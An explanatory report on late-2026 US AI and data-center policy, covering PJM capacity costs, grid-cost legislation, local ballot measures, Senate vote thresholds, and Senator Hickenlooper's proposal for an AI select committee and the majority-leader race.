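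PJM's market shows how large this effect can be. PJM holds auctions in which power plant owners promise to have their plants available in a future year. In the auction for the year starting June 2025, the price rose from about $29 to $270 per MW per day, and the total cost rose from $2.2 billion to $14.7 billion. PJM's independent market monitor estimated that the auction would have cost $9.3 billion less without existing and expected data centers. That is roughly $140 for each of the 67 million people in the region, though businesses pay much of it. Power plant closures and new auction rules also pushed up the price.

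One remedy is to require data centers to bring their own power supply. PJM proposed cutting off large users during shortages if they had not arranged matching new generation, but in October FERC rejected most of the plan. It found that the cutoff provision intruded on the states' authority and appeared discriminatory (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan*). A House bill would instead offer faster connections to data centers that bring new generation and batteries (Office of Rep. Tonko, *Power for the People Fact Sheet*).

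### How much data centers have raised bills

Data centers' effect on bills has so far varied by region. The PJM auction is strong evidence that they have raised costs in PJM's region, but that region does not represent the whole country. Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found that between 2019 and 2024, states with faster growth in electricity demand tended to have lower average prices as a result. This is consistent with cases where upgrades are cheap and a new customer helps pay for the existing grid. But most of that period came before the largest data centers opened, and spare capacity shrinks as more of them connect.

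King and colleagues estimate that the September text of BAAJA would reduce the average household's annual electricity bill by a modest $50 to $78 in 2040. Part of the savings would come from the ban on charging other customers for data centers' costs, and part from connecting cheaper power plants.

Goggin and colleagues estimate that data centers could pay $55 billion in transmission costs under the bill, $35 billion more than under current policy. If the whole $35 billion went to American households, each would save about $260 in total. Businesses would get much of it, so a typical household would save less. The savings are worthwhile, but a rise in power prices like the one in PJM could cancel them out.

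### The November ballot measures

Voters in many towns and counties had already turned against data centers by the time Hickenlooper spoke. Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026) cites a CNBC count of 41 local measures to restrict data center construction on ballots in 10 states on 3 November. Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026) reports that the industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota.

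The results are good evidence of strong opposition where people organized a vote, but those places are not a random sample of the country. Opponents complained about water use and air pollution as well as utility bills, and a rule on grid costs addresses only the bills.

Hickenlooper also demanded that data centers first guarantee they will not bring loud noise, hazards or nuisances, which addresses these complaints more directly. He did not say who would enforce this guarantee. Local governments usually control noise through zoning and building permits. A county could set a noise limit at the edge of the site, require the company to pay for independent measurements, and fine it for each day it exceeds the limit. It could also restrict how often the company tests its backup diesel generators, which cause noise and air pollution.

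## The route through the Senate

From January 2027 Hickenlooper's party, the Democrats, will control both chambers of Congress, but they will have too few senators to pass AI rules alone. Republicans can block most bills unless 60 senators vote to end debate, and Democrats will hold at most 56 seats, according to Hickenlooper's letter of 19 November. President Trump could also veto any bill Congress passed.

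### The votes a bill needs

A simple majority can pass a bill in the Senate once debate ends. But debate has no time limit, so opponents can hold a bill up indefinitely, a tactic called the filibuster, unless 60 of the 100 senators vote to stop them. Overriding a veto takes two thirds of the members voting in each chamber. If every senator votes, the numbers are:

| Step | Votes needed | Republicans needed if all 56 Democrats agree |
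|---|---|---|
| Pass a bill once debate has ended | 51 | 0 |
| End debate | 60 | 4 |
| Override a veto | 67 | 11 |

The 56 include independents, such as Bernie Sanders, who caucus with the Democrats. In the House, overriding a veto takes 290 votes if all 435 members vote.

Even a popular compromise can fall short of the two-thirds vote needed to override a veto. The permitting bill passed the Senate 62 to 33 in November with support from both parties, but an override would have required 64 of the 95 senators who voted.

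Sponsors of an AI bill can't count on all 56 Democrats either. Thirty of them opposed the permitting bill, and MPR News' *Schumer is reelected Democratic leader, defeating an insurgent challenge from Van Hollen* (2026) describes many of the incoming senators as moderates from Republican-leaning states. For each Democrat who votes no, the sponsors need one more Republican vote.

A few Republicans are plausible partners. John Thune of South Dakota, the Republican leader, said of the most advanced models that "guardrails there make sense to me" (Kight, Nichols and Santaliz, 2026, *Thune sees role for Congress on AI — Trump does not*). Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, pressed for a vote on their own AI bill in September (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). Shelley Moore Capito is already Hickenlooper's partner on the VET AI Act.

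But they have not agreed on one text. Two weeks after Thune's remark, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that it was unclear whether senators could even introduce a bipartisan bill before the election. Republicans may also want something in return for their votes, most likely limits on state AI laws. Hickenlooper has not said whether he would agree to that.

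Public opinion gives both parties a reason to negotiate. *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI* (Hickok and Rotenberg, 2026) cites an NBC exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. The question combined the two subjects, so the poll can't show how many voters were thinking of frontier models and how many of data center construction near their homes.

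Senators can avoid a separate fight over each AI bill by attaching AI rules to a bill that Congress has to pass, as they are trying to do by adding the chip measures to the defense bill. They can also use budget reconciliation, which needs only a simple majority but excludes provisions whose effect on the budget is incidental. A tax on data centers might qualify, but a testing requirement for frontier models probably would not.

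A majority could also weaken the filibuster by voting to reinterpret the Senate's rules. Van Hollen campaigned on changing congressional procedures so that companies could not stall bills they dislike indefinitely (Popli 2026, *Van Hollen Puts AI at Center of His Challenge to Schumer*). Even without a filibuster, Democrats would still face Trump's veto.

Every bill that has not become law expires when the current Congress ends on 3 January, so Hickenlooper would have to introduce the VET AI Act for a third time in the next Congress.

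### What Trump has said about AI rules

In mid-September Trump saw no role for Congress in AI, as Kight and colleagues' headline indicates, and Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) described him as still opposed to regulation. He softened a little in the following weeks, though he did not endorse any AI safety bill in these statements:

- On 4 October he announced an AI task force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'...*
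- In early November he said "I don't mind guardrails", provided they do not leave the United States far behind China, as Reuters reported in *Trump says AI risks can be managed...*
- On 19 November, the day of Hickenlooper's letter, he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" need careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation". Bloomberg reported this in *Trump warns against robust regulations...*

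The White House Accord includes outside audits, so he evidently accepts some checks on AI companies, but he has preferred agreements with the companies to laws.

Trump's condition about China is close to Hickenlooper's own position, so a bill that required testing without slowing the companies much might have a chance. A ban on self-improvement would be much harder to reconcile with opposition to "robust regulation". Trump also signed the permitting bill with its charges on data centers, which suggests that he will accept binding duties on technology companies if a bill gives him something else he wants. That is weak evidence about frontier models, because the bill's main purpose was to speed up energy permits.

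### The letter to Schumer and Van Hollen

Hickenlooper wrote to the two candidates for majority leader while both were still looking for votes. Frank and Scribner (2026), in *Colorado senators dodge Schumer question*, reported on 17 November that he had not committed to either man. The winner needed 29 of the 56 votes.

The majority leader largely decides which bills, including those on AI, reach the Senate floor. Floor time is scarce, and one contested bill can take up more than a week of it. An attempt to end debate usually takes two days to reach a vote, and up to 30 more hours of debate can follow. Opponents can force the Senate through this process twice, before it takes up a bill and again before it passes the bill.

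In the letter, which his office published, Senator John Hickenlooper names three priorities for the new majority: affordability, accountability and AI safety. He calls the next two years an "audition", the word he had used in Detroit. Most of the letter is about AI, including how it relates to entry-level jobs, household energy bills, farmers' water supplies, extreme inequality and the risks of war, blackouts and terrorism.

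Hickenlooper wants the next leader to have a "day-one plan for responsible regulation". His wording is firmer on some parts of the plan than on others. The plan "should include" support for third-party evaluation, measures against cyberattacks and biological weapons, and clear rules to hold AI companies accountable. The Senate needs to "examine" how to promote competition and open-source innovation. It should only "consider" a ban on recursive self-improvement and a select committee on AI.

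A leader could have such a plan ready on the first day by deciding which bills to move, in what order and through which committees. Hickenlooper does not name a bill or set a deadline for a vote, so either candidate could have agreed with the letter without promising anything specific.

Unlike the interview, the letter does not mention China or praise the companies' speed, perhaps because Hickenlooper was writing to fellow Democrats and not speaking to executives. His interest in open-source innovation fits poorly with his discomfort about sharing technology with China, since Chinese developers can download open models.

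### How a select committee works

A select committee is a congressional committee set up for a particular subject, in addition to the standing committees. Hickenlooper was at least the third Democratic senator to suggest one for AI in 2026. On 29 September, Ben Ray Luján of New Mexico called for a bipartisan one, arguing that Congress needs a dedicated institution to keep up with the technology (Keith, 2026, *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI*).

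Ruben Gallego of Arizona had made a more detailed request in a letter to Thune and Schumer by 10 September. *Gallego Urges Senate Leadership to Establish Bipartisan Senate Select Committee*, from his office, links the request to the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who warned about a rush to build self-improving AI. Gallego argued that Congress doesn't have to settle experts' disagreements about timelines and probabilities before responding.

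The Senate would normally create the committee as follows:

1. A senator introduces a resolution that describes the committee's subject, size and powers.
2. The Committee on Rules and Administration reviews it.
3. The full Senate adopts it by a simple majority. The resolution does not go to the House or the President, so Trump could not veto it.
4. The party leaders choose the members, and the Senate provides money for staff.

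Opponents can filibuster the resolution in the third step, so Democrats would need Republican help there too. A standing committee can usually create a subcommittee by a vote of its members. Commerce could therefore set up a panel on AI without Republican votes, but the panel could cover only subjects that Commerce already handles.

The resolution would have to settle several questions that Hickenlooper's letter leaves open.

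The Senate can let a select committee send bills to the floor, as it did with the Select Committee on Intelligence in 1976. Without that power, an AI committee could hold hearings and recommend laws, but another committee would have to act on its recommendations. Hickenlooper writes that an AI committee "could complement" the existing committees, which suggests it would lack that power. Gallego also asks for recommendations.

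**Subpoenas.** Standing committees can subpoena people, legally requiring them to testify or hand over documents, but a select committee has this power only if the Senate grants it. Gallego explicitly asks for it, while Hickenlooper asks for "power and resources" without saying which powers. A committee with subpoena power could demand the evidence that Anthropic redacted from METR's report on the company's research speed. Government officials are harder to compel. When the Senate's Watergate committee subpoenaed President Nixon's tapes, he refused and the courts declined to enforce the subpoena.

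Gallego wants both parties represented in the committee's membership and leadership. Hickenlooper does not mention Republicans, and he argues that the committee would position Democrats as the party Americans trust. That argument may appeal to the colleagues he was writing to, but it gives Republicans a reason to oppose the resolution.

A temporary committee can suit a problem with an end date. In 1998 the Senate created one for the "year 2000" computer problem and closed it after the date passed. AI has no end date, so the Senate would have to renew the committee or make it permanent.

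A select committee's main advantage would be a staff that follows AI full time and sees how issues handled by different committees fit together. The same company may need chips, testing standards and power lines, which the Banking, Commerce and Energy committees oversee, respectively. Subpoena power alone would not justify a new committee, because existing committees already have it. The Banking Committee authorized a subpoena for the Commerce Secretary in December.

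### Objections from both parties

The proposal quickly met resistance. Associated Press' *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly* (2026) covered the debate among Senate Democrats the day after the letter. Some incoming committee chairs worried about the idea, and Ron Wyden of Oregon wanted specifics. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee until January, said the proposal "makes no sense".

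A new committee could take hearings, publicity and perhaps bills away from the chairs of existing committees. The Commerce Committee has the most to lose. Future of Life Institute's *AI Primer for Congress* (2025) lists interstate commerce, science and technology policy among that committee's subjects, along with oversight of the Federal Trade Commission and NIST, which would write Hickenlooper's guidelines.

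Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on Commerce, is in line to become its chair. On 7 October she released her own principles for AI regulation, which include a federal role in testing, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026). A select committee would need months to choose members and hire experts, while Commerce could start work on a bill in January. This is a good argument against waiting for a new committee before passing anything, but a weaker argument against creating one, because the two committees could work at the same time.

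Cruz may object to what the committee would likely recommend as well as to the committee itself. Roll Call's *Ted Cruz looks to advance Trump AI strategy with new framework* (2025) reports that he proposed a "light-touch" approach under which companies could request two-year waivers from certain federal regulations. He also wanted to prevent "burdensome" state rules. A committee whose supporters want new safeguards would probably favor more regulation.

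### The candidates' answers

Van Hollen replied to Hickenlooper on 23 November with a plan, which Giella reported in Newsweek. As majority leader, he would move bipartisan bills on AI safety, affordability and national security, set up a bipartisan joint committee, and strengthen oversight by the existing committees. His bills would require independent evaluation and make developers liable for the risks they create.

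A joint committee has members from the Senate and the House. It could save time by holding one set of hearings instead of two, but the House would have to agree to create it. Congress rarely lets joint committees handle bills. One exception was the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which could send nuclear bills to both chambers from 1946 until Congress abolished it in 1977. Van Hollen wants his committee to develop legislation, but Giella does not quote him on whether it could send bills to the floor itself.

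He also called for reviving the Office of Technology Assessment, which studied technical subjects for Congress until Congress cut off its funding in 1995. Congress never repealed the law that created the office, so it could reopen the office by funding it again. The office could help every committee judge claims such as a company's estimate of how dangerous its model is, and its experts would not depend on the executive branch or the AI companies. Unlike a committee, it could not issue subpoenas or write bills.

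Schumer did not publish a comparable plan in response. His spokesperson told Newsweek that Schumer had been working for months with incoming committee chairs and other Democrats on an AI agenda, so that they could "hit the ground running" in January. The promised legislation would address risks to national security, workers and consumers while keeping America "at the forefront of innovation". The incoming chairs were also the people most likely to see a select committee as a rival.

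Hickok and Rotenberg, of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, were more concerned about secrecy than about which committee did the work. As majority leader in 2023, Schumer organized nine "AI Insight Forums," closed to the public and press, where senators met technology executives and others. The resulting report emphasized funding for AI and, in Hickok and Rotenberg's view, gave little attention to guardrails. They want public hearings and a wider range of witnesses.

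They think the closed meetings also contributed to the failure of AI bills during Schumer's time as majority leader. That is hard to establish because Schumer blamed Republicans for leaving the negotiations, and the Senate held public hearings on AI in the same period, including one on AI fraud that Hickenlooper chaired in 2024. Still, open hearings would let outside experts challenge what companies tell senators. A committee could hear trade secrets or details of dangerous abilities in private and hold the rest of its sessions in public.

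### How far other Democrats agree

Hickenlooper is closest to the rest of his party on China. In 2025 Chris Coons of Delaware and the Republican Tom Cotton introduced a resolution on preserving American dominance in AI. Coons said that prosperity and safety depend on winning the AI race, according to his office's *Senators Coons, Cotton introduce resolution to affirm America’s artificial intelligence dominance* (2025). In June, Elizabeth Warren and other members of the Senate Banking Committee called for action on a bill to keep advanced chips from China, according to the committee's *At AI Hearing, Warren Probes Witnesses on National Security, Economic Risks* (2026). Van Hollen also wants stronger export controls.

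Democrats disagree more about how fast American companies should develop AI. Hickenlooper approves of their speed. Elissa Slotkin of Michigan wants an immediate pause on advanced model development, data center construction and chip sales to China (Popli, *Slotkin Calls for Pause on Advanced AI Development, Chip Sales to China*, 7 December 2026). Sanders would go further and ban superintelligence.

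The voluntary VET AI Act is milder on testing than Van Hollen's plan, but Hickenlooper's letter suggests he and Van Hollen may now be closer. Hickenlooper also differed from most Senate Democrats over the permitting bill, though its charges on data centers were not always the reason.

In June, Roll Call described Democrats as divided between those who want to compromise with Republicans and those who want sweeping regulation. Hickenlooper's record fits the first group, since his main AI bills have Republican sponsors. The statement from Schumer's spokesperson, like the Detroit interview, pairs safeguards with American leadership. Fortune's "Democrats' AI line" therefore fairly describes one wing of the party, including its Senate leader, but leaves out senators who want to stop or pause the work that Hickenlooper wants America to lead.

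### Schumer's election and the committee

Senate Democrats elected Schumer majority leader on 1 December. ABC News' *Chuck Schumer elected Senate majority leader, staving off challenge from Van Hollen* (2026) cites two people familiar with the results who said he won by 38 votes to 12, which leaves six of the possible 56 votes unexplained. The ballot was secret, so Hickenlooper did not have to reveal his choice.

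The result is weak evidence of what Democrats think of Van Hollen's AI plan. MPR News reports that Schumer and Van Hollen agree on most issues and that Van Hollen argued the party needed a new face. Schumer's allies credited him with the midterm victory and pointed to his experience dealing with Trump. Some senators were also negotiating for committee seats or leadership posts before the vote.

Schumer and Van Hollen appeared together afterwards and promised to cooperate. Van Hollen said Democrats had agreed to change "how business is done" in Congress, but ABC News reports no commitment from either man to a select or joint committee on AI.

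Hickenlooper has kept pressing for legislation. He released a video on 24 November about an AI "tipping point" and another on 3 December, the day of the Nvidia hearing, in which he called on Congress to pass AI guardrails immediately, according to Targeted News Service. The next natural opportunity to create a select committee is in January, when the parties negotiate the size and budgets of Senate committees. Republicans can filibuster that agreement too, so Schumer will have to bargain with Thune over committees whether or not he adds one for AI.
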